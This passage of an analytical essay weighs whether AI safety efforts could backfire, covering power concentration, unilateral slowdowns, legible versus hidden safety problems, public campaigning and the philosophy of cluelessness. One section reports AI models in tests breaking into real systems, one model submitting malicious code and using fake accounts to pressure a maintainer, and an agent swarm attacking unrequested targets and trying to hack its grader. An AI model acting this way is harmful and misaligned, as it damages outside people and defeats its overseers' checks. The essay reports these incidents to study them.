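| 50% | 16.7 points | 5 points | +11.7 points |

With these invented figures, only someone who puts the chance of losing control above 15% should favour concentration. The threshold rises to 30% if abused power is twice as bad as loss of control, and falls to 7.5% if it is half as bad. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky suggests that a human who took over the world might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering on purpose, which would raise the threshold. But all these thresholds lie well inside Wiblin's range, so people with exactly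 the same values could still want opposite policies.

The assumption that concentration cuts the risk by a third matters just as much. If it cut the risk by only a twentieth, someone who puts the risk at 50% would gain 2.5 points and lose 5, and nobody in Wiblin's range should want concentration. Evidence on how much better a few companies coordinate than many could therefore help people agree on the policy even if they never agree on the odds of disaster.

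Toner gives one reason to expect a modest benefit, at least against criminals and terrorists. The first company to build a system with a new ability needs enormous computing power, but a few years later many groups can build an equivalent system cheaply. Limiting the ability to a few groups would then require intrusive control over who owns chips and how they use them. She would rather use those few years to prepare defences, for example against engineered diseases. She acknowledges that this may not be enough time, and that her argument applies less to AI systems that pursue their own aims.

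Karnofsky thinks that almost any AI policy pushes towards or away from centralised power, and that its chance of doing harm therefore approaches 50%. Technical research also influences policy, so it carries some of the same risk.

A few measures may reduce both dangers. Wiblin points out that a method for finding goals an AI acquired by accident might also find a secret loyalty that someone planted in it. Karnofsky has come to put more weight on protecting AI models from sabotage, as opposed to theft. If three of ten companies with similar models can keep attackers out, a thief can still steal a model from the other seven, but sabotaging those seven would still leave the world three models it can trust. This is also a reason to have more than one developer.

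The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, has tried to plan for both dangers. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. These goals may conflict, because each additional developer would also have to agree to go slowly.

### Slowing down alone

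Supporters of slower AI development want to give safety research time to catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, and that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

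In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (its learned parameters). No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if needed.

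The AI Futures Project simulated how long Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only 2–3 days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic kept doing research, and any improvements its staff find in the meantime can go into the run when it starts. At 2.5 days each, Anthropic would need about 150 such delays to postpone dangerous capabilities by a year.

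Longer waits at a later stage would cause more delay. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not an independent check on Lifland's estimate.

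The estimate of 2–3 days leaves out whatever Anthropic does with its six weeks. In the previous section's example, the safety field makes 8 units of progress a year, so 2.5 extra days add about 0.05 units. Nearly all the benefit of the delay must therefore come from better security and alignment at Anthropic, or from other companies following its example.

A laboratory that stops developing AI on its own could help less cautious rivals. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and whose wife co-founded it, says many people in the industry don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expects they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they could more easily win and hire ambitious researchers. He thinks that even if everyone who shares his fears left AI development, progress would slow only slightly. A report described by Fudan University similarly argues that a laboratory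 pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. The report calls for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, with checks that each is complying.

One reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) puts rough figures on this argument. It supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful company builds powerful AI, but 60% if anyone else does. Suppose also that Anthropic has a 35% chance of getting there first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

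0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 60% = 67%

If Anthropic stopped for good, the chance would fall to 60%. If a delay reduced Anthropic's chance of being first from 35% to 30%, the overall chance would be 66%. The delay would be worthwhile only if Anthropic used the time to raise its own chance from 80% to above about 83%, or if the delay had benefits elsewhere.

This calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence does not affect how the other companies behave. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that a company racing at the front induces others to race too, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose that competition with Anthropic makes the others hastier, lowering their chance of success from 60% to 45%, and that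 their chance would return to 60% if Anthropic stopped. The overall chance with Anthropic in the race is then about 57%, so stopping would be better. Staying and stopping would be equally good if competition lowered the others' chance to about 49%.

No one has measured how rivals respond to a careful company, so it is unclear whether a long pause by one developer would do more harm than good. A six-week delay is too short to do much harm or good by changing the race between developers, although Amodei calls it very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers wondered whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a sham.

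A joint slowdown gives no participating company an advantage. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed, notes that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This is some evidence against Karnofsky's claim that rivals don't want to slow down, but public support requires little sacrifice from a company until someone enforces a slowdown.

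Even supporters of a slowdown disagree about what form it should take. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research quickly and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. One signatory of the employees' statement warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

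### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Slowing down may not gain much time, and some safety research may reduce the time available. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, makes this argument about research in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can easily understand it, such as a model that helps people make weapons. They will probably refuse to allow an AI's release while they can see such a problem, so solving it may bring the release forward. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may allow the release before it is solved. One example Dai has tried to draw attention to is whether AI systems can reason well about philosophy, where people have few ways to check the answers.

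If leaders do wait for the visible problems to be solved before releasing an AI, someone will solve them by then even if any one researcher doesn't help. Extra work on them only brings the release forward and leaves less time for the hidden problems. Suppose the visible problems need four more years of work and the hidden ones six, with different people working on each. Leaders release the AI after four years, when the hidden problems still need two more years of work. If more researchers join the visible work and finish it in two years, leaders release the AI when the hidden problems still need four. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or negative expected value, much like work on AI capabilities.

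The argument depends on leaders waiting. Let *w* be the probability that they would hold back an AI with an unsolved visible problem. If they would not, solving the problem lowers the chance of disaster by *v*. If they would, solving it brings release forward and raises the chance of disaster by *h*. The expected reduction in risk is

(1 − *w*)*v* − *wh*

If *v* is 10 percentage points and *h* is 5, the work is beneficial when *w* is below two-thirds. One critic of Dai's argument expects competition to push leaders to release an AI even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. On that view, *w* is low and ordinary safety research is safe to do.

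Some evidence supports each side. Anthropic delayed its next model because it wanted better alignment and security, which is how Dai expects leaders to behave. But it delayed by only weeks, and its employees and others say the pressure to keep going is intense. RLHF also fits Dai's pattern, since it made chatbots ready to sell by fixing faults that any customer could see. A company's willingness to wait probably also depends on the problem, since it has more reason to fix a fault that drives away customers than one that might matter only in a much more powerful system.

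Some readers broadly agreed with the argument but not with its proposed mechanism. One said it was close to their own thinking, but was not very worried that progress on visible problems would give people unfounded confidence. Karnofsky does worry about this, and gives the example of research on detecting AI systems that scheme against their developers. The research might work but make people think they have solved more than they have, or it might fail after drawing effort away from a method that would have succeeded.

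If Dai is right, a project can go from helpful to harmful while it is under way. Research on a hidden problem is valuable until leaders understand the problem and insist on a solution. After that, more work on it mainly speeds up release, and researchers should move to a problem that is still hidden. Dai considers it safer to make hidden problems visible, since that gives leaders a reason to wait. A reader objected that visibility is a matter of degree, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem may be the best way to make it clearer.

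### Taking the argument to the public

Campaigners warn voters as well as leaders about AI's dangers, hoping that public pressure will produce laws that experts could not obtain by talking quietly to officials. This could backfire if AI safety becomes one party's cause or if an angry campaign discredits the experts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports the dispute over whether to take that risk.

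Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would stop focusing on extinction risk in favour of issues that draw bigger crowds, such as bans on new data centres. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. Alex McCoy, who works for an advocacy group, answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what the laws contain. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Leicht can cite this as a reason to expect a broad movement to neglect the issue, but it can also support McCoy's side as a reason to find allies.

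Campaigning about AI risk might also lead to violence. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer argues that decades of dire climate warnings have led to less violence than one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people, and that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. The attack shows that violence is a real possibility, but one case can't show whether campaigning makes it more or less likely.

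Polls so far show little sign of a partisan split over the pace of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults thought so in October, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is consistent with the 2025 ranking, because people can be concerned about extinction and still care more about jobs or their children.

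The November elections also went fairly well for the campaigners. Transformer's later analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly, that pro-safety groups had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also concluded that AI had probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Many of those measures concerned data centres, whose opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution, according to Capital B. This partly supports Leicht's argument, because the voters who acted most clearly on AI were not voting about extinction.

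On this evidence, public attention has helped the cause of regulation more than harmed it. It is unclear how much campaigners contributed, because people were also reacting to job losses, higher bills and a series of alarming incidents. A split could still develop once Congress has to vote on specific legislation.

### Safety tests that reached real systems

Some of those incidents began as safety tests. Companies and governments test whether new AI models can hack into computers, so they can add safeguards or withhold a model before it does damage. Testers often turn off a model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do. In 2026, several tests affected people outside the laboratory.

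Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

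The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described a separate case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In a July test with internet access, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

A third incident involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets no one had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

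The investigators learned a good deal from these failures. When the UK institute replayed its scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person, the model did not attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the same model often said that attacking would be harmful, so a model's stated judgement may be a poor guide to what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they had become safer or better at recognising tests. The Hugging Face attack also exposed an older mistake. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI discovered only after the attack that it had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board.

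The Hugging Face incident caused little known harm and produced important lessons, and Amodei cites it as one of his two main reasons for wanting a slowdown. But the lessons do not justify careless testing, because testers could have run the same tests in proper isolation. The UK institute's most useful finding came from its replay, so testers might have discovered it without involving an outsider. The message board is a better example of something that might have stayed hidden without a real attack.

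The balance could also change quickly. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a test had a 1% chance of releasing a swarm that did $200 billion of damage, its expected cost would be $2 billion. Few tests would be worth that, so a procedure that was worth using in 2026 could do more harm than good in 2027.

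### Writing about dangerous AI

Language models learn from text, and much of the text about AI describes machines that deceive people or turn on them. Safety researchers publish such descriptions as warnings. A model that learns from these warnings how AI systems behave might behave the same way, so publishing them could help cause that behavior.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the training text discussed AI behaving badly or well. No one can run a similarly controlled experiment on a law or a protest.

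Training models on extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased their misaligned behaviour. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour with methods such as RLHF, weakened both effects but did not remove them.

The experiment is good evidence for one way a warning could do harm, since more text about misaligned AI made these models behave worse. It does not show whether publishing a warning does more good than harm, because the benefit comes from people reading it and acting on it, which no experiment on a model can measure. It also does not show how much difference one author makes. The researchers deliberately increased the share of such documents, while a new article about dangerous AI joins a vast amount of existing text. The most capable commercial models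 are also much larger than the ones tested and go through extensive post-training.

Developers can probably prevent much of this harm with little effort. The researchers recommend choosing pretraining text with alignment in mind, and adding enough documents about well-behaved AI might outweigh the warnings. Stopping publication of the warnings would be a poor remedy, because people would lose the whole benefit of being warned and models would still learn from a century of science fiction.

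### A list of possible harms

Elias Schmied, who compiled *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* in June 2026, left two of these cases off the main list. Schmied doubts that stories of doom in training data are a major factor, because they are a small part of the text and post-training pushes models away from imitating it. The experiment only partly supports the second reason, since post-training reduced the effect without eliminating it. Schmied is also less worried about slowing only the careful companies now that Anthropic leads. That may be premature, because a leading company that stops can still be overtaken.

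The main list includes several harms that would be much harder to test:

- Keeping AI under human control makes it more likely that some people will take over the world, which might be worse than if AI did.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make them hostile to the people controlling them.
- AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and strict control might then harm them on a large scale.
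- As the field grows and becomes more professional, its members may become less honest and think less clearly.

Readers added more, including the possibility that AI safety draws attention away from other threats that turn out to be more urgent.

Even so, Schmied's "maybe 60%" looks much more hopeful than Karnofsky's odds of worse than 51/49, but Schmied was judging the whole field so far, while Karnofsky was judging one person's work by its effects over billions of years. Wiblin suggested that some projects might have odds of 60/40 if judged only 20 to 50 years ahead. Karnofsky broadly agreed that a narrower aim allows more confidence, but said that most people who enter the field have a wider aim.

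He also agreed that doubling all the work in the field would have better odds than 51/49, because the errors of different projects partly cancel out. If every project has a 51% chance of doing good, all have effects of the same size, and each succeeds or fails independently, about 160 projects together have a 60% chance of doing more good than harm, and 1,000 projects have a 74% chance. But AI safety projects are far from independent. Many rely on the same beliefs, such as that slower progress is safer or that human control is better than the alternative, and if one of those beliefs is wrong, many projects will do harm together.

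*Quotes*, a forum post that collects several of these arguments, is more sceptical than either Schmied or Karnofsky. It argues that no one can weigh the good and bad effects of any attempt to reduce the risk from AI precisely enough to call it positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary choice.

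## Is there reason to act when the net effect cannot be estimated?

*Quotes* argues that every estimate of the net effect of AI safety work depends on an arbitrary choice. If so, people who want to do good may have no reason either to do that work or to avoid it. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone has no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. The debate about cluelessness began with small acts of kindness, and the strongest version of the problem concerns attempts to influence the distant future.

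### Effects nobody can foresee

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used cluelessness to attack consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. His argument starts from the fact that many acts change who will be born. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves shows that even helping an old lady across the road does this. The helper gets home slightly later and delays other people on the way. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different child, who will do different things and have different descendants.

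A person deciding whether to act can therefore foresee almost none of the consequences. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false, because if it were true we could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in initiating the Holocaust, and we plainly can tell.

Greaves rejects two easy replies. The first is that an act's effects fade over time, but the number of people whose existence it changes grows with each generation. The second is that the hidden good and bad effects cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent hidden effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will typically be about 80 away from zero, so a visible benefit of 1 barely changes the chance that the act turns out well.

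Greaves replies that a decision should depend on expected value. For every way that helping the old lady could lead to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible way that not helping her could. The hidden effects will be large, but their expected value is zero, so the act is still worth +1 in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it gives no reason to hesitate.

Lenman had objected that such reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle contradicts itself if applied without limits. It gives a book's cover a 1/2 chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a 1/10 chance if they are ten colours including red. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be right, because people need one to interpret medical trials. The forum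 post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Lenman's paper, argues that no principle is needed, because nobody has offered a reason against helping. Either answer seems adequate for the case of the old lady, though *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes Greaves's distinction between simple and harder cases.

### Specific reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the harder cases complex cluelessness. In these cases, we have specific reasons to think that the hidden effects of acting would be systematically better than those of not acting, we have other reasons to think they would be worse, and it is unclear how to weigh one set against the other.

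Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rate it highly because the nets save young children's lives. Saving children also affects how many people live later, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign-funded health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we aren't justified in assuming they cancel out.

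Most disputed AI safety actions have the same structure. For example, a pause by one careful laboratory might give safety researchers more time, or it might help a careless rival. These effects depend on quite different facts, so assigning 50% to each would be a guess.

### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers think that a person in this position should have imprecise credences, which represent a belief by a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

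If the evidence supports any probability of success *p* from 0.4 to 0.7, the action that gains 10 or loses 12 has an expected value, 22*p* − 12, that ranges from −3.2 to +3.4. Under one natural rule, one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in that range. By that rule, neither acting nor refraining is better than the other.

Being unable to compare acting with not acting does not make them equally good. If they were equal, a small bonus for acting would make it the better choice. Adding 0.5 to both outcomes gives a range from −2.7 to +3.9, so the net effect could still be negative or positive. A person can therefore learn something favourable about an action and remain just as unable to compare it with the alternative.

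Two actions can sometimes be compared even when their ranges overlap. A second action that gains 11 or loses 12, with the same probability of success as the first, has an expected effect between −2.8 and +4.1. That range overlaps almost entirely with the first action's, but the second action is better whatever the probability.

Greaves considers three rules for what a person with such a range may do.

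| Rule | When an action is permissible | Acting or refraining in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No alternative is better at every probability | Both are permissible |
| Restrictive | No alternative is better at any probability | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Permissible if best at every probability, impermissible if best at none, otherwise indeterminate | Indeterminate for both |

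She tentatively prefers the third because it best explains why these choices feel so uncomfortable. The liberal rule makes a clueless choice look much like a choice between two equally good options, which people don't agonise over.

She also doubts how deep the problem is. Choosing a job, having children or raising taxes to pay for schools can have all three features of complex cluelessness, but most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Either people should be more troubled by these choices, or donors should be less troubled by theirs, or the three features do not fully explain donors' discomfort.

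### Consequences nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that complex cluelessness is the normal condition of anyone who judges actions by their total consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times. The cause is unawareness, which means that people have not thought of some possible consequences and picture others only vaguely. For example, "AI takes over" covers an enormous number of different futures, some far worse than others.

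DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, gives the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, one needs reason to expect that an ideal reasoner would give it the higher expected value.
2. If one's grasp of the consequences is too coarse, one has no such reason.
3. For any two actions, our grasp of their total consequences is that coarse.

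His main example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have harmful aims. He divides possible futures by whose values govern a civilisation that spreads into space. The table below uses one set of his figures, on an arbitrary scale of value. He invented them to show how little the evidence rules out.

| Who shapes the future | Change in probability from the research | Value, first case | Value, second case |
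|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that took power from people | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Well-meaning people | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Ill-meaning people | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In both cases the research works as intended and makes an AI takeover less likely. The sign changes only because a future shaped by well-meaning people has a much lower value in the second case.

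With the other figures in the second case unchanged, the research is beneficial only if the human future is worth more than about 1.42, roughly twice the AI future, because nearly half the probability taken from AI moves to "anything else", which is worth nothing here. Rejecting the assumption that rule by well-meaning people is worse than rule by AI is therefore not enough to make the research beneficial. A critic would have to narrow several of the ranges, and DiGiovanni sees no principled way to do so.

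An intervention can have an unclear sign even when it mostly has its intended effect. In another of his examples, a project reduces the probability of an AI takeover by 11 percentage points, adding 10 to the probability of a good human future and 1 to that of a bad one. The project does net harm if the difference in value between the takeover and the worse, bad human future is more than ten times the difference between the good human future and the takeover.

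DiGiovanni calls the considerations nobody has thought of the "catch-all". The known considerations are not a fair sample of it, since people tend to notice ideas that interest them, that their friends discuss or that justify doing something. He therefore thinks it would be a mistake either to extrapolate from the known considerations or to assume that the unknown ones cancel out. The philosopher William MacAskill assumes that remote, chaotic effects do cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new drawback should change what we expect of the considerations still undiscovered, and nobody knows by how much.

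He also appeals to past reversals. Many animal advocates thought persuading people to eat less beef was clearly good, but then they noticed that some people would eat chicken instead. Since a cow provides as much meat as many chickens, more animals might suffer.

### Letting better-informed people decide

An obvious response is to postpone the hard choices by saving money, doing research and recruiting capable successors, who could act later with more knowledge.

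DiGiovanni thinks these plans have the same weakness as direct action. Recruiting people and gaining influence are large interventions, and a movement that warns about AI can also attract people who want to build it. Quieter plans have side effects too. A donor who saves might lead others to save money they would have spent on something urgent, and research might draw someone's attention to a bad idea. DiGiovanni's central objection is that such side effects could influence events that determine the course of history, and could easily matter more than the intended benefit.

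Waiting to keep options open can also have an uncertain sign. In the earlier formula, waiting was worth 6 − 26*q*, where *q* was the chance that delay would lose the opportunity and cause a further loss of 20. If *q* could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, waiting is worth between +3.4 and −1.8.

One critic replies that unawareness gives a special reason to build capacity, because people with more resources can respond to considerations that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni accepts this advantage but says it does not help if the side effects dominate. His objection is more convincing against founding a movement, which has many known ways to backfire, than against putting money in a bank. He has shown that banking the money could do harm, but concluding that the possible harm is too large or too vague to compare with the benefit requires a further judgement.

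### How wide should the range be?

In a 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill accepted that beliefs about the far future may be imprecise, but denied that this undermines the case for trying to improve it. DiGiovanni quotes their view that every probability assignment in a reasonable set implies that reducing AI risk saves, in expectation, more than 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. That would also rule out a negative expected value.

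DiGiovanni thinks they greatly understate the ways such work could backfire. Neither side has derived its range from evidence, so the disagreement is about which extreme estimates a reasonable person must take seriously.

Another reply is that human guesses only need to be slightly better than chance to give us reason to act. Good forecasters beat chance on difficult political questions, so perhaps their guesses about the distant future also contain some information. DiGiovanni answers that forecasters learn from questions that resolve within months or years, and nobody has been scored on a prediction about the next million years. Their guesses might instead reflect fashion or shared bias. A weak signal of unknown quality would then be like the 0.5 bonus, which did not settle the comparison.

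Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad argued in 2020 that people who are clueless about the net effects of their actions can reasonably use rules of thumb that simplify or ignore distant effects. Simple rules can do better than detailed models when data are scarce, partly because detailed models overfit. This is a good defence of how people make ordinary decisions. But DiGiovanni asks why anyone should expect a given rule to lead to better total consequences, and there is no track record to show whether a rule for improving the far future does so.

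In August 2026 an online forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it attracted 76 essays. The three judges, who included DiGiovanni, said none had significantly changed their minds. Two of the prize-winners criticized the rule that requires agreement across the whole range.

Magnus Vinding objected that a single outlying probability can overturn the verdict. If the chance of success in the example runs from 0.54 to 0.9, the expected value runs from −0.12 to +7.8, and the rule gives no verdict because a tiny part of that range is negative. Vinding suggested measuring how strongly the range favours an action, for instance by dividing the difference between the two options' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with not acting, acting scores 0.97 in this example but only 0.03 with the original probability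 range of 0.4 to 0.7.

The difference between those scores reflects something the strict rule leaves out. However, lowering the bottom of the original range from 0.4 to 0.38 changes its score from 0.03 to about −0.03. Jesse Clifton, another judge, doubted that anyone could say where the ends of a real range are. Vinding's measure therefore helps most when a range is clearly lopsided, and DiGiovanni denies that this is ever true of ranges for judgements about the far future.

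Elliott Thornley showed that some actions can be ruled out even when probabilities are imprecise. Suppose policy A gains 10 if slower AI progress is safer and loses 10 if it is not, policy B does the reverse, and policy C loses 1 either way. Neither A nor B is better than C at every probability that slower progress is safer. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of zero at every probability, which is higher than C's −1. An impartial person therefore has reason to reject C, which contradicts the claim that no action is ever preferable to another.

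Clifton called this a neat argument but doubted that people could identify such actions in practice. The argument also doesn't eliminate A or B. An action can be best at one probability and terrible at another, as when one estimate favours working for a careful AI company and another favours campaigning to stop it.

### Can a movement learn from its errors?

Ngo's history of AI safety describes many apparent backfires, but he rejects the conclusion that the field is clueless. In an online exchange with DiGiovanni, he argued that people often act sensibly without a model of the consequences. For example, someone can reasonably trust their disgust at spoiled food without knowing why it evolved. Ngo thinks people can similarly trust an instinct for honesty, because it helps groups cooperate and avoid pointless conflict.

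DiGiovanni replied that instincts about food come from long experience with the problem they solve. Cooperative instincts helped small groups survive, which is very different from making the far future better for everyone. Ngo pointed out that people have always faced unprecedented choices, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s. DiGiovanni was not sure that those people knew what they were doing either, if they cared about results over a long enough period.

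Ngo then compared the AI safety movement to an organism going through adolescence. Some of its actions had backfired and others had succeeded, and he thought the lessons might matter more than the damage. In *What just happened?* he had been similarly hopeful about alignment researchers, because they think unusually seriously about their effect on the world.

DiGiovanni answered that the damage already done might matter more, or that the movement's next few decisions might, and that the movement would make those decisions before it had learned enough. Ngo asked whether a theory of social movements as good as twentieth-century economics would help. DiGiovanni said it would not, because people could not test such a theory on anything similar enough to founding a movement to improve the far future.

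A movement can learn only from results it can observe. AI safety researchers can find out whether companies used a published method to sell chatbots, and can change what they publish next time. This supports Ngo's argument as it applies to effects over the next few years or decades. But researchers cannot observe whether publishing the method improved the world a thousand years later, and success over a decade may be a poor guide to effects that distant.

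If new reversals are becoming rare, that might be some indirect reason for confidence. One critic of DiGiovanni says that the people he knows in the field now discuss more precise versions of ideas they already had in 2016, and that few recent discoveries have overturned their conclusions. DiGiovanni replies that people often know about a risk in outline but underrate it until someone describes exactly how it would happen. Reversals might also be rarer only because people have stopped looking for them.

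### Setting the unknown effects aside

Some philosophers accept that nobody can estimate an action's total effect and propose deciding without it. Their approach, called bracketing, bases a decision on the effects one can assess and sets aside those one is clueless about. A donor could then buy bed nets because they save children, without taking a view on how the nets will affect the population in the year 3000. Bracketing treats the other effects as giving no usable reason for either choice, but does not assume that they cancel.

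The first difficulty is how to group the effects. Suppose an action will reduce Ann's welfare by 1 unit. It will also affect Ben and Carla in one of two ways, and nobody has any idea which.

| Person | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | +10 | −5 |
| Carla | −5 | +10 |
| **Total** | **+4** | **+4** |

Bottom-up bracketing evaluates the effect on each person separately. It sets Ben and Carla aside, since either might gain or lose, and rejects the action because it harms Ann. Top-down bracketing uses the largest group whose total effect can be assessed. Here that is all three people, who are certain to gain 4 in total, so it favors acting.

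One of the prize-winning essays defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that reasons to help come from particular people, and Ann is the only one with a definite complaint. DiGiovanni says the essay moved him towards that version. But in this example the bottom-up version rejects an action that is certain to raise total welfare, which is a serious drawback for an impartial view.

The second difficulty is that setting aside "unknown effects" may not leave only the near ones. A bed-net donation clearly harms people in the distant future who will exist only if it leads to a particular disaster, and clearly benefits those who will exist only if it leads to something good. Including the first group in the calculation counts against the donation, while including the second counts in its favour. Bracketing by period or place might avoid this, but it would require a reason to count an effect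 in 2050 and not one in 2150.

DiGiovanni also questions how much weight a bracketed conclusion deserves. The case for saving a child seems weaker to him when the remaining effects are unknown than when they are known to cancel. He finds bracketing more persuasive in personal cases. Sparing a loved one pointless pain seems right to him even if nobody can say how it will affect the rest of that person's life.

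### What the argument leaves standing

If DiGiovanni is right, no one can justify an action by claiming it makes the whole future better. That is a serious problem for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and for anyone who supports AI safety mainly because of the vast number of people who might live later.

His argument leaves other reasons to act. He says people can still act on honesty, compassion and care for those they love. Someone who has made a promise to a colleague has a reason to keep it even if nobody knows how keeping it will affect the next millennium. An agency with a legal duty to protect a seabird for fifty years can still compare ways of doing so. If someone aims to stop AI-assisted fraud this year, people can also check whether they succeed.

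*Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* quotes a judge who argues that, under any plausible morality, one should save two drowning children instead of one, other things being equal. That is a comparison of consequences, so its defenders must still explain why they may count the two children and ignore the descendants. Bracketing is an attempt to explain this. Without such an explanation, the compassion that DiGiovanni leaves in place is hard to apply to strangers, because helping one person may increase suffering elsewhere.

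*A case for ignoring unawareness* holds that if the argument leaves us with no reason to choose anything, we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni replies that other reasons remain, so a person who ignores the argument might break a promise or deceive the public for a benefit that nobody can estimate. This reply is strongest when the plan for the far future conflicts with an ordinary duty. When the two agree, as when an engineer makes an AI system less likely to hurt its present users, ignoring the argument changes little.

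Suspending judgement is not a reason to do nothing either, because refraining is also a choice with unknown effects. In the example with a range from −3.2 to +3.4, the value of refraining compared with acting ranges from −3.4 to +3.2, so we cannot say that either option is better.

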